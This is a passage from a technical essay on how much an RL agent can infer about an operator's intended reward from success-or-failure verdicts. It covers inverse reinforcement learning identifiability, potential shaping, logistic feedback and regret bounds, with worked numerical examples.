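Now suppose the agent can reach every outcome, including repairs of every duration. Two operators both accept any repair finished within an hour. One has no preference among those repairs, while the other would much rather have hers in five minutes. They give the same verdict on every outcome and differ only in how they rank the acceptable ones, so wider experience can't distinguish them.

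Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, describes training in which the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. A model that always gives the same correct answer then scores as well as one that varies its answers among all the correct ones. Infinitely many ways of behaving share the top score, and the reward doesn't favor any of them over the others.

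Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this can reduce performance. They trained a neural network to draw a box around an object in a photograph. The score for each attempt was the area where the network's box overlapped the correct one, divided by the total area the two boxes covered, so a perfect box scored 1. One version of the network learned from this score. Two others received only a pass or fail, with a pass mark of 0.5 for one and 0.75 for the other. The training method for full scores reduces to the one used for the pass-or-fail versions when rewards are only 0 or 1. All other settings were the same.

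The researchers then counted how often each version's best guess scored above three levels, with these approximate results:

| Feedback during training | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | 78% | 63% | 39% |
| Pass or fail at 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |
| Pass or fail at 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |

All three versions did equally well at the easiest level. Each pass-or-fail version matched the full-score version up to its own pass mark and fell behind above it. A box that barely passed earned the same reward as a nearly perfect one, so training didn't reward the network for improving it. The researchers tried four different numbers of attempts per image, and more attempts didn't make up for the missing information.

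This is evidence about performance rather than inference, since the networks' task didn't involve inferring what anyone wanted. But someone trying to infer that would lack the same information, because the verdicts at 0.5 alone don't show whether the researchers wanted precise boxes or merely adequate ones.

The higher pass mark did no harm here, because the version trained at 0.75 did as well as the others at 0.5. In other cases, a stricter check can make successes too rare to learn from.

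Varying the pass mark can recover the lost degrees. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026), which trains language models to write programs that solve physical equations, shows that its graded score is equal to an average of pass-or-fail verdicts. Imagine a check that accepts a program if its error is below some tolerance, and that picks a new tolerance each time from an exponential distribution with average T. A program with error E then passes with probability

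e^(−E/T)

which is the graded score. With T = 1, a program with an error of 0.1 passes about 90% of the time, and one with an error of 1 passes about 37% of the time. Repeating an outcome is pointless under a fixed check, but here it gradually reveals how good the outcome is.

An operator whose patience varied from day to day would unintentionally provide this information. She would accept five-minute repairs more often than fifty-minute ones, so the agent could eventually infer that she prefers speed. To infer how strongly, it would also need to know how her patience varies. The count of 4,096 assumes that verdicts come from a single fixed condition, and hers would not.

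We can know a person's condition completely and still not know why she wants it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. If she prefers the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Alice makes the same choice either way, and she would give the same verdict if the assistant served her vegetables and she accepted them.

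Marklund and colleagues prove, using a three-state example, that mistaking a means for an end can make an agent perform very badly. The agent usually waits in a common state with zero reward. From there it can move to a stepping stone, where the reward is −1 per step, and then to a goal that gives a large reward and sends it back to wait. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and the average wait is 98 steps. A full cycle then takes about 100 steps and gives a total reward of 99, or about 0.99 per step. Now suppose the agent has wrongly learned that the stepping stone is worth 5 in itself. Under the rewards it has learned, staying there averages 5 per step, while completing the cycle averages only 1.05. It therefore stays on the stepping stone forever and actually receives −1 per step, the worst possible result. The theorem covers only this example, though they expect the problem to arise in more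 complicated settings where the goal is hard to revisit and the stepping stone is easy to stay on.

Experience of more situations can separate two reasons only if the reasons lead to different verdicts in some situation the learner can reach. Suppose the operator wants her data intact either because customers use them or because a regulation requires her to keep them for seven years. In the eighth year, she might accept a repair that wipes the old data if the regulation was her only reason, and reject it if customers still need them. If the agent's record ends before then, it contains no evidence about which reason is hers, even if it includes a verdict on all 16 outcomes.

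## What do the results on inverse reinforcement learning show?

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer tries to infer an expert's reward function from her behaviour, whereas the repair agent has only verdicts. Researchers have spent more than two decades proving what the observer can and can't recover. Some of their results are about rewards in general, so they also apply to verdicts.

The question behind inverse reinforcement learning is older than the term. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer who sees an optimal control policy can recover the costs it minimises, and economists took up similar questions in the 1970s. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain why finding a reward function that fits the observed behaviour isn't always enough. As the economist Robert Lucas argued, people behave differently when the rules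 around them change. To predict their new behaviour, an observer needs the rewards that actually motivate them, because rewards that only reproduce their present behaviour may give the wrong prediction.

### A reward of zero fits every expert

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return. The set is large, and it always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, because every policy, including the expert's, is optimal when no action earns a reward.

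Cao and colleagues mention another reward function that fits too easily. It gives a reward for the action the expert takes in each state and none for any other action. If the reward is the same in every state, the expert's policy is optimal. An observer who explained the engineer's behavior this way would conclude that she copies the disk before a repair because she likes copying disks.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the expert's policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies do equally well. However, they offered it as a heuristic, and the expert's behaviour doesn't show that her real reward function is the one with the widest margin.

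### How rewards can change while the best policy stays the same

A year earlier, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, had described a way of changing a reward function that never affects which policies are best. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its potential. Then replace the reward R for each step from s to s′ with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount rate. This is *potential shaping*.

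Take a world with two states, A and B. At each step, the agent can stay or move to the other state. The reward R is 1 for a step that ends in B and 0 for a step that ends in A. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 5.

| Step | R | Change, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from A to B | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Stay in B | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

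R gives the same reward for every step that ends in B. R′ gives a large reward for entering B, a small one for staying there, and a negative one for leaving. Under both, the best policy is to go to B and stay. Starting from A, this policy's total reward under R is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. Under R′, the total is also 10, with 5.5 from the first step and 4.5 from all the later ones. Starting from B, the total is 10 under R and only 5 under R′, but every other policy's total from B is also 5 lower under R′, so the ranking stays the same.

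This works for any potentials because almost all of the added terms cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return, and the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and so does every later pair. In an attempt that goes on indefinitely, discounting shrinks the remaining Φ term towards zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀). That amount depends only on where the attempt began, so it doesn't change how different ways of acting compare.

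Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that any change to the rewards other than adding differences in potential or multiplying by a positive number can alter the best policy in some environment. An observer who sees only one environment faces even more ambiguity. In the two-state world, a fine of 50 for leaving B wouldn't change the best policy either, although no combination of potentials and a positive multiplier turns R into that reward function.

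### Which kinds of data leave the least open

Skalse and colleagues used facts like these to build a general method for comparing sources of evidence. They treat each data source as a function from reward functions to data. Its ambiguity is the grouping described earlier, which puts reward functions together if they would generate identical data. One source is at least as informative as another if it distinguishes every pair of reward functions that the other distinguishes.

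They then proved what several data sources leave undetermined, assuming unlimited data from one environment and a correct model of how the data arise. In the table, a "complete attempt" begins in a starting state and runs to the end.

| Data source | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Rewards on impossible steps |
| The exact return of every complete attempt | Potential shaping with Φ = 0 in every starting state, and rewards on unreachable steps |
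| Noisy comparisons of complete attempts | The same, except that Φ can be any number that is equal in all starting states |
| Preferences between gambles over complete attempts | The same as for noisy comparisons of complete attempts, plus multiplying all rewards by a positive number |
| The behaviour of a noisy expert | Any potential shaping, rewards on unreachable steps, and how a step's reward divides among its chance results |
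| The behaviour of an optimal expert | Any change that keeps the same best actions in the states she visits |

The sources in the table can't all be ranked in a single order from best to worst. Preferences between gambles reveal how a reward is divided among chance outcomes, but not the scale of the rewards. A noisy expert's behaviour does reveal the scale if the observer knows how noisy she is, but it leaves that division ambiguous. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources, each informative where the other is ambiguous, leaves less ambiguity than either source alone. They add that most of the sources they studied have similar ambiguities within one environment.

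Noise makes comparisons more informative, which may seem odd. In the model they use, a judge prefers an attempt with return G₁ to one with return G₂ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(G₁ − G₂)))

where a larger β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, she prefers the better attempt 88% of the time if the returns differ by 2, and about 52% of the time if they differ by 0.1. Over many repetitions, her error rate shows how far apart the attempts are. A judge who never errs shows only which one is better. The advantage depends on the errors following this exact formula, as Skalse and colleagues point out, and it would disappear under many other kinds of noise.

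### When ambiguity is harmless

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the learner will use the reward function. Skalse and colleagues treat each use as a function that takes the reward function as input. A source is good enough for a given use if all the reward functions it fails to distinguish give the same result.

Computing the best policy in the same environment requires little information about the reward function. The behaviour of an optimal expert is consistent with more reward functions than almost any other source of data, so almost any other source is enough to work out how such an expert would behave. The exception is comparisons without noise. Suppose the possible attempts have returns of 0, 4 and 10, and the agent must choose between getting the middle one for certain and an even chance of the worst or the best. The gamble is better because its average return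 is 5. If the returns were 0, 6 and 10, the certain option would be better, but a judge who never errs would rank the three attempts in the same order both times.

Using the reward function in another environment is far more demanding. Suppose an engineer often restarts a server, and the restart clears the fault half the time. Her choices depend only on the average reward for a restart, so a reward of 1 for clearing the fault and 0 for failing fits her behaviour no better than −9 for clearing it and 10 for failing. Both average 0.5. If she then gets a tool that always clears the fault, the reward for using it is 1 under the first function and −9 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the odds of an action's outcomes differ between the two environments. The learner could assign any average reward there and still fit the data. Their theorem requires rewards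 that depend on where a step ends, as rewards for success normally do.

### An expert who sometimes chooses worse actions

Cao and colleagues studied a noisy expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for varying her actions. They measure this variation by entropy, a standard measure of randomness, and a parameter λ sets the size of the bonus. The expert therefore takes every action sometimes, and better ones more often.

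Since she takes every action, long observation reveals the exact probability π(a|s) that she takes action a in state s. Even so, an observer can choose any number v(s) for every state and find a reward function that fits:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states the action might lead to. Under this reward function, the expert behaves as observed, and the *value function* v(s) is the total reward she can expect from state s onwards, including the bonus. The behaviour therefore determines the reward only up to the choice of v, which is arbitrary.

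Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n degrees of freedom in the rewards. In the two-state world, the policy gives two independent numbers for four unknown rewards.

The observer can't separate the immediate reward for an action from the value of where it leads. When the engineer copies a disk, the observer can't tell whether the engineer enjoys copying or wants the copy later.

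Observing a second expert who has the same rewards but is less patient can help to tell the candidate reward functions apart. If Φ(B) is −5 instead of 5 in the two-state world, moving from A to B earns −3.5, staying in B earns 1.5, moving back to A earns 5, and staying in A still earns 0. At γ = 0.9 the best policy is still to go to B and stay, for a return of 10 from A. But at γ = 0.5 that policy returns −3.5 + 1.5, or −2, so an impatient expert stays in A. Under the original R, an impatient expert would still go to B, so watching both experts distinguishes the two reward functions.

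Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the reward function shared by two noisy experts, up to an added constant, if the experts' discount rates or environments differ enough that a certain set of equations has only trivial solutions. In the two-state world, any two different discount rates are enough. The constant can't be recovered because adding the same number to every reward never changes anyone's choices. However, the observer has to estimate the experts' policies from limited data, and Cao and colleagues note that small errors in these estimates can become large errors in the reward when the experts' discount rates and environments are too alike.

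### What a deadline reveals

The choice of v was free because the attempts never ended. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) studied noisy experts who stop after a fixed number of steps. In their terms, weak identifiability means that the total reward for each whole attempt can be recovered, and strong identifiability means that the reward for each step can be recovered, in both cases up to an added constant.

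In this model, if each action has only one possible result and the expert always starts in the same state, the total rewards of whole attempts can always be identified up to a shared constant. An attempt's probability grows exponentially with its total reward, so comparing the probabilities of two attempts gives the difference between their totals. Each total is a known combination of step rewards, so recovering the step rewards means solving equations.

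An attempt of exactly two steps from A can visit A then A, A then B, B then A, or B then B. The total rewards for these four paths are enough to solve for the four step rewards. They also distinguish R from the shaped R′ (with Φ(B) = 5), because the discounted potential of the final state no longer shrinks to zero. Moving to B and staying earns 1.9 under R and 5.95 under R′, while moving to B and returning earns 1 under both. A noisy expert would therefore end in B more often under R′.

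Some environments don't allow enough different attempts to identify the rewards. If every action in state A leads to state B and every action in B leads to A, then adding 1 to all the rewards in A and subtracting 1/γ from all those in B changes no decision, because the agent can't control how often it visits each state. Kim and colleagues prove that, where every state-action pair can lead on to every other, the step rewards are identifiable with a long enough deadline if and only if the agent isn't locked into a cycle of this kind. A single state in which the agent can stay put is enough to break the cycle, so they suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to learn what a mouse values should build a maze in which the mouse can stand still. Cao and colleagues extended the result to environments that involve chance, under stricter conditions on how much the actions affect where the agent spends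 its time.

Randomness in the environment can also leave no evidence of the reward in an expert's behavior. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the next state is completely random whatever the agent does, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest. An expert who wants to reach that state can't make it more likely, so she acts at random, just as she would if every state had the same reward.

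### Experts who discount like people

The results so far assume exponential discounting, in which each extra step of delay reduces a reward by the same factor. People seem to be better described by hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward t steps away by 1 + kt. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with a gym membership. Joining gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the benefits a step after that give 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at first, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she prefers to go home.

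What she does depends on how she handles this conflict. A "resolute" person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A "naïve" one joins and then goes home. A "sophisticated" one foresees this and never joins, so an observer who sees her decline can't tell whether she has no interest in fitness or knows that she wouldn't go.

Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity can be harmful even without a change of environment. They consider noisy versions of all three types in environments where every attempt eventually ends. In nearly all such environments, for any reward function, there is another reward function that produces the same behaviour but has different best policies under exponential discounting. The exception is when the two kinds of discounting treat a one-step delay alike. An assistant trying to help such a person follow the best exponentially discounted plan couldn't work out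 that plan from her behaviour.

Using the wrong model of the expert creates a separate problem. In their longer 2024 analysis, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which inaccurate models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the models improved. More recent work still starts from the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli want to reproduce an expert's behaviour under new conditions, but reward functions that explain the old behaviour equally well may lead to different policies under the new conditions.

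### Where success verdicts fit

Skalse and colleagues don't include success-or-failure verdicts in their ordering. The derivation below uses their definitions to add these verdicts, but it is not a published theorem.

Suppose the check gives the verdict "resolved" exactly when an attempt's return is at least some fixed number c. A reward function then fits the verdicts if and only if it gives every achievable attempt a return on the correct side of c. For example, suppose c is 5 and four possible attempts, with no steps in common, have returns of 9, 7, 4 and 0. Another reward function could give them returns of 5, 80, −3 and 4.9. The verdicts would be the same, even though the two successful attempts have switched order, as have the two failed ones, and a different attempt is now the best.

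If attempts share steps, changing the reward for one step changes several returns at once, so fewer reward functions fit the feedback. Fewer also fit when many attempts have returns close to the threshold, since even a small change will push one of them across.

Threshold verdicts never reveal more than exact returns, because the return and the threshold determine the verdict. An optimal expert would always choose the attempt with a return of 9, which shows that it is the best, but only the verdicts show that the attempt with a return of 7 is also acceptable. The verdicts don't show which of the two is better. By the theorem on combining sources, an agent that had both the verdicts and the expert's choices would know more than it could learn from either alone.

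Now suppose instead that success is partly random, and an attempt with return G succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G − c)))

This is the *logistic* function, the same formula as for noisy comparisons, except that the check compares every attempt with one fixed standard. With β = 1 and c = 5, an attempt with a return of 5 succeeds half the time, one with a return of 7 succeeds 88% of the time, and one with a return of 4 succeeds 27% of the time. An agent that repeats an attempt often enough can estimate p and rearrange the formula:

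G = c + (1/β) log(p / (1 − p))

With unlimited verdicts of this kind, the agent can therefore learn the exact return of every attempt it can repeat. If it doesn't know c, it can learn only the differences between returns, as it could from noisy comparisons of complete attempts. If it doesn't know β either, it can learn those differences only up to an unknown scale, and the verdicts are equivalent to preferences between gambles.

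Telling two returns apart takes more tries when they are further from the standard. Returns of 5 and 6 have success rates of 50% and 73%, and about 33 tries of each would make that difference twice its standard error. Returns of 9 and 10 have success rates of 98.2% and 99.3%, and would need roughly 760 tries of each to meet the same criterion. Some algorithms learn directly from logistic verdicts, without first estimating every return.

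Knowing the return of every attempt isn't always enough to work out how it divides among the steps. In the two-state world, if every attempt starts in A and has no deadline, R and R′ give each attempt the same return, so the agent can't learn from any number of verdicts whether a step in B is worth 1 each time or 5.5 on arrival and 0.5 after that. If every attempt lasted exactly two steps, the agent could work this out from the four equations given earlier. But if the operator cares only about the finished result, how the return divides among the steps isn't part of her intended problem, so the agent doesn't need to determine it.

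### Conditions that no simple reward can express

All of this assumes that some reward function represents what the operator wants. The usual kind is a *Markov* reward function, which depends only on the present step. Abel and Ho describe a 2021 theorem by Abel and colleagues about dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward function expresses such a division if every acceptable policy has a higher expected return from the start than every unacceptable one. The theorem shows that there are divisions no Markov reward function can express.

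A small example shows why. An agent patches two servers in turn, using method X or method Y on each. The operator doesn't mind which method it uses, provided that it uses the same one on both, so that her staff have only one procedure to remember. She accepts XX and YY and rejects XY and YX. Let x₁ and y₁ be the rewards for the two methods on the first server, and x₂ and y₂ those on the second. The returns for the two acceptable courses add up to

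(x₁ + γx₂) + (y₁ + γy₂)

and the returns for the two unacceptable courses add up to

(x₁ + γy₂) + (y₁ + γx₂)

These sums are equal, so the acceptable returns can't both be higher than the unacceptable ones. A threshold c doesn't help, since two returns of at least c can't have the same sum as two returns below c.

The difficulty arises because the reward function has no memory. If the state at the second server records the method used on the first, a reward of 1 for using the same method again solves the problem. Abel and Ho also describe a result by Bowling and colleagues (2023) for agents that choose based on their whole history. For these agents, a Markov reward function can represent preferences between policies exactly when the preferences satisfy the four standard axioms for consistent choice between gambles and a fifth condition about time.

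The repair agent's list of candidate conditions does not have this difficulty. One verdict on each of XX, YY, XY and YX is enough to identify the operator's condition among all 16 ways of sorting the four outcomes into successes and failures. If a learner considered only memoryless reward functions, none of them would fit those four verdicts, even though the check had made no mistakes.

### Evidence from choices and evidence from results

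Several results about learning from experts also hold for learning from success-or-failure verdicts. Neither source determines the rewards on steps the learner can't reach. Verdicts also can't reveal potential shaping that leaves every return unchanged, and whether an ambiguity is harmless still depends on how the inferred reward is used.

Ng and Russell point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any expert's policy optimal. Success-or-failure feedback can rule this reward out, because a zero reward gives every attempt the same return. If an attempt succeeds exactly when its return reaches a fixed threshold, one success and one failure are enough.

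The agent also can't use the theorem about two experts. Different discount rates or environments help an observer because a noisy expert's choices show how strongly she prefers one action to another. A threshold verdict shows only whether an outcome passes or fails, even though new environments can let the agent reach new outcomes.

When outcomes depend on chance, a check on the result can reveal more than an expert's choices. The engineer who restarted servers chose the restart before she knew whether it would work, so her choice reflected only its average reward. A check can return "resolved" when the fault clears and "unresolved" when it doesn't, so it shows which outcome the operator wants. In Kim and colleagues' random world, an expert's behaviour reveals nothing about which state has the higher reward. But if the check accepts only attempts that end in that state, an agent that moves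 at random will eventually find out which one it is.

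## Can a learner succeed without identifying the problem?

A learner whose only goal is to get the feedback "resolved" can succeed without answering many questions about the intended problem. It only has to find a way of acting that works, even if it doesn't know why. How quickly it can find one depends on what it knows in advance.

Researchers usually measure a learner's success by its *regret*, which is the gap between the best possible policy's chance of success and the learner's, added up over all attempts. If the best policy succeeds 90% of the time and the learner's succeeds 70% of the time, the attempt adds 0.2. If a learner never improves, its regret grows in proportion to the number of attempts. If regret grows more slowly than that, the average shortfall per attempt shrinks towards zero. A mistake about what the operator wants adds to regret only if it makes success less likely.

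### One verdict at the end of each attempt

*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that takes a fixed number of steps and then receives a single verdict. One example is a robot folding clothes, where it is easy to check whether the clothes ended up folded but hard to score each movement.

The verdict is partly random. A list of d numbers φ, called *features*, describes each attempt, and the attempt succeeds with probability

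p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·φ))

where w is a list of d weights, and w·φ means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. This is the logistic function again. The learner can calculate the features of any attempt, but it doesn't know the weights.

For the repair agent, the features could be F, A, D and L, each 1 if true and 0 if false, plus a constant feature that is always 1. Suppose the weights are 5 for F, 4 for D, 0 for A and L, and −6 for the constant. A repair that leaves the data intact then has a weighted sum of 3 and succeeds 95% of the time. If the data are lost, the sum is −1 and the repair succeeds 27% of the time.

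The learner does four things before each attempt after the first, which it makes at random:

1. It fits the weights to the verdicts so far, choosing those that make the recorded verdicts most probable, with a penalty on large weights.
2. It estimates how the world works by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state.
3. It adds a bonus to the predicted success of any attempt whose features it has rarely tried, and another for actions it has rarely taken.
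4. It picks the policy with the highest prediction, bonuses included.

The bonuses make untested methods look good, so the learner tries them. If a method fails repeatedly, its bonus shrinks and the learner moves on.

Chatterji and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret of this method grows no faster than the square root of the number of attempts N, apart from logarithmic factors. Increasing N from 10,000 to 1,000,000 therefore raises the bound on total regret about tenfold and lowers the bound on the average shortfall per attempt to about a tenth of its earlier value.

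This result describes how regret grows with N, and the multipliers are large. One part of the bound contains the factor √d × d³, which is about 36,000 for d = 20 features. Since regret cannot exceed N, a bound of 36,000 × √N is no use until N passes 1.3 billion.

The same part of the bound contains the square root of κ, the *curvature constant*. The slope of the logistic curve shows how much a small change in the weighted sum changes the chance of success, and κ is the largest value that 1 divided by the slope can take. If the weighted sum can go as far as B in either direction, then

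κ = e^B + e^(−B) + 2

(The paper gives e^B as an upper limit, which is slightly too low. At B = 0 it would be 1, but κ is 4.)

| Largest weighted sum, B | κ | √κ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 150 | 12 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 148 |

When attempts almost always succeed or almost always fail, even a large error in the weights barely changes the predicted verdicts, so the learner corrects it slowly.

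Step 4 can also take a lot of computing, because the best policy may depend on everything that has happened so far in the attempt. Suppose the weighted sum is −3 before the last step, and the learner can leave it there or gamble on an even chance of raising or lowering it by 2. Leaving it gives a 5% chance of success, and gambling gives 14%. At +3, leaving it gives 95% and gambling gives 86%. Chatterji and colleagues offer a faster version for problems where the features add up step by step and the learner can explore all of them. Its bound grows with N^(2/3) instead of √N, partly because it uses some attempts only to explore, about 10% of them around the thousandth attempt and 1% around the millionth.

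### The features do much of the work

All this depends on the learner knowing the features. The repair agent began with 65,536 candidate conditions, but here it has five weights to estimate, because someone has already told it which qualities of an outcome could matter and that their effects add up. If the list of features left out D, no choice of weights could express a wish to keep the data intact, and the theorem would not apply. Chatterji and colleagues leave more general reward models as an open question.

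A problem can be hard even when the learner has the right features. An operator who wants one exact combination of 20 settings fits the logistic model, with a positive weight for each setting she wants on and an equal negative weight for each one she wants off. But if 20 correct settings are to succeed 95% of the time and 19 only 5% of the time, each weight must have a magnitude of about 6. The weighted sum for an attempt with every setting wrong is then −117, and κ is more than 10^50. The square-root bound still holds, but it is useless at any realistic number of attempts, so it doesn't conflict with Angluin's proof that such a search can take about a million questions.

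With suitable features and moderate weights, the learner can succeed and still get the weights wrong. On servers where the alarm stops exactly when the fault is gone, F and A always have the same value, so only the sum of their weights affects the verdicts. Weights of 5 and 0 predict the same successes as 0 and 5. The learner chooses 2.5 and 2.5 because large weights are penalized by the sum of their squares, and 2.5² + 2.5² is half of 5². It then gives the silent alarm half the credit for every success, although the operator doesn't care about the alarm. This adds no regret, because the best policy on those servers is the same either way.

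Low regret also limits the evidence that could correct such mistakes. If total regret is 1,000 after a million attempts, at most 10,000 of those attempts (1%) can have used policies that fall short of the best policy by 0.1 or more. The learner collects fewer and fewer verdicts on behaviour it has judged inferior, though those verdicts would often show why it is inferior.

### Would a score for each step help?

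*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that a learner that receives a reward at every step can have only a small advantage over one that sees only the total reward for each attempt. The paper's learner works from a fixed set of past attempts and their total rewards, which are numbers rather than success-or-failure results. It finds step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, then passes them to any standard method that requires step rewards.

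How well this works depends on *coverage*, which compares how often a new policy would take an action in a given state with how often the recorded attempts did. Suppose each attempt has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, the state is just the step number, and the recorded actions were chosen at random. A new policy can take any single action at most twice as often as the recorded attempts did, but it can produce a particular sequence of 20 actions up to 1,048,576 times as often. Jia and colleagues prove that the single-step ratio, here 2, is the one that matters, along with a factor that grows moderately with the length of the attempt.

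This is surprising because errors in step rewards can cancel. If one step's reward is 5 too high and another's is 5 too low, the total for an attempt that includes both is still right, but a new policy might take only one of them. The proof relies on the fact that what happens after an attempt reaches a state doesn't depend on how it got there. If the accumulated error differed between attempts that arrived at the same state, what followed couldn't cancel all of these errors, so some totals would be wrong. In states that appear often in the data, the accumulated error must therefore be almost the same however an attempt got there, so the errors cancel in the same way for a new policy that passes through those states.

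The errors that survive are a form of potential shaping, so they don't change how whole policies compare.

Jia and colleagues also prove that a learner can deliberately replace the true step rewards with *advantages* and still get the same best policy. An action's advantage is how much the expected total changes if the agent takes that action once and otherwise follows a fixed policy, which can be any policy. Using the expected total after each action, without subtracting the fixed policy's expected total, can lead to a worse policy because adding up these totals counts later rewards repeatedly.

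For language models, much of this benefit disappears. If the state is all the text so far, different answers never share a state after they diverge. Jia and colleagues note that coverage of single steps then amounts to coverage of whole attempts.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis to a learner that gathers its own data. They again find that totals are nearly as good as step rewards when coverage is good, meaning that a single collection of data could cover the states and actions of every policy the learner might use. Their method needs roughly as many attempts as a comparable one with step rewards, multiplied by the number of steps. But the learner must estimate rewards and plan its policy together. If it first settles on rewards that fit its record and then plans with them, it can keep going to places where it learns nothing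 new, and in the worst case it never recovers.

Chen and colleagues also construct two-step problems with d unknown weights, where the number of attempts needed grows roughly with d² if the learner sees the reward for each step, but exponentially with d if it sees only the total. They prove the exponential growth by showing that learning from the total alone is as hard as a known problem in which the reward is max(0, x), where x measures how well an action matches a hidden direction.

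A total reward can contain less information than the rewards for the individual steps. Suppose the first step earns x and the second earns max(0, −x). The total is max(0, x), which is 0 whenever x is negative. A learner that sees the first reward can tell whether x is −5 or −1 and improve from there, but a learner that sees only the total gets 0 in both cases.

The two results from Chen and colleagues are compatible because coverage must be very poor in the hard problems. If coverage were good, their method would solve those problems in a reasonable number of attempts. With step rewards, the learner doesn't need good coverage because it can exploit the simple form of each reward, but the total reward doesn't preserve that form.

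### What a verdict costs compared with a total

Jia and Chen's learners receive numerical feedback. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) directly compares numerical feedback with success-or-failure verdicts. It divides each attempt of H steps into m equal segments and gives the learner feedback at the end of each. The feedback is either the segment's total reward with some noise or a random verdict whose probability of success is the logistic function of that total.

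With totals, dividing attempts more finely made little difference. With verdicts it made a very large one, because their bound on regret contains the factor

e^(H × r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest possible reward for a step. If H × r_max is 20, the factor is about 22,000 with one verdict per attempt, 148 with two and 12 with four. Du and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid nearly the same exponential factor on the hardest problems.

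This is again because the logistic curve is flat at very high and very low totals. Shorter segments have smaller totals, which keep the verdicts in the steep part of the curve.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in problems with too many states to list, where the learner describes each step by known features. They also let the learner choose where to divide its attempts into segments, and equal segments gave the best bound.

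In Chatterji and colleagues' theorem, regret grows with the square root of the number of attempts, multiplied by an exponential factor. Replacing B with H × r_max / m in the formula for κ gives a constant in Du and colleagues' algorithm, and the square root of that constant gives their exponential factor. Jia and colleagues avoid this factor by using numerical totals. When they use logistic comparisons between attempts instead, their bound also includes a factor exponential in the range of rewards.

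Finer grades don't automatically remove the exponential dependence on B. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) replaced the success-or-failure verdict with a score that has several levels. They proved the same square-root growth, but their margin of error still grows exponentially with B. Their simulations used a smaller margin that left out the exponential constants.

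The learner in Chatterji and colleagues' study aims for the highest chance of "resolved", while the one in Du and colleagues' study aims for the highest expected reward underlying the verdicts. In the example of the gamble at −3, the first learner should take the gamble and the second should be indifferent, because the gamble leaves the average sum unchanged. The second aim requires inferring more about what produces the verdicts, but only enough to choose a good policy.

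### Which of the correct answers?

A reward of 0 or 1, as noted earlier, doesn't favour any correct answer over another. In training language models, engineers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Dymetman analyses what this penalty selects. The model then maximises

(chance of a valid answer) − β × KL(q ‖ a)

where a is the starting model's distribution over answers and q is the new one. KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of log(q(y)/a(y)) over answers y drawn from the new model. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they separate. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

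The best distribution has a simple form. Multiply the starting probability of every valid answer by e^(1/β), leave the invalid ones alone, and rescale so that everything adds up to 1. In Dymetman's example there are five possible answers, and the first three are valid:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 (invalid) | Answer 5 (invalid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 22% | 18% | 25% | 25% |
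| β = 1 | 14.6% | 32.2% | 26.3% | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| β = 0.2 | 19.9% | 43.7% | 35.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Limit as β approaches 0 | 20% | 44% | 36% | 0% | 0% |

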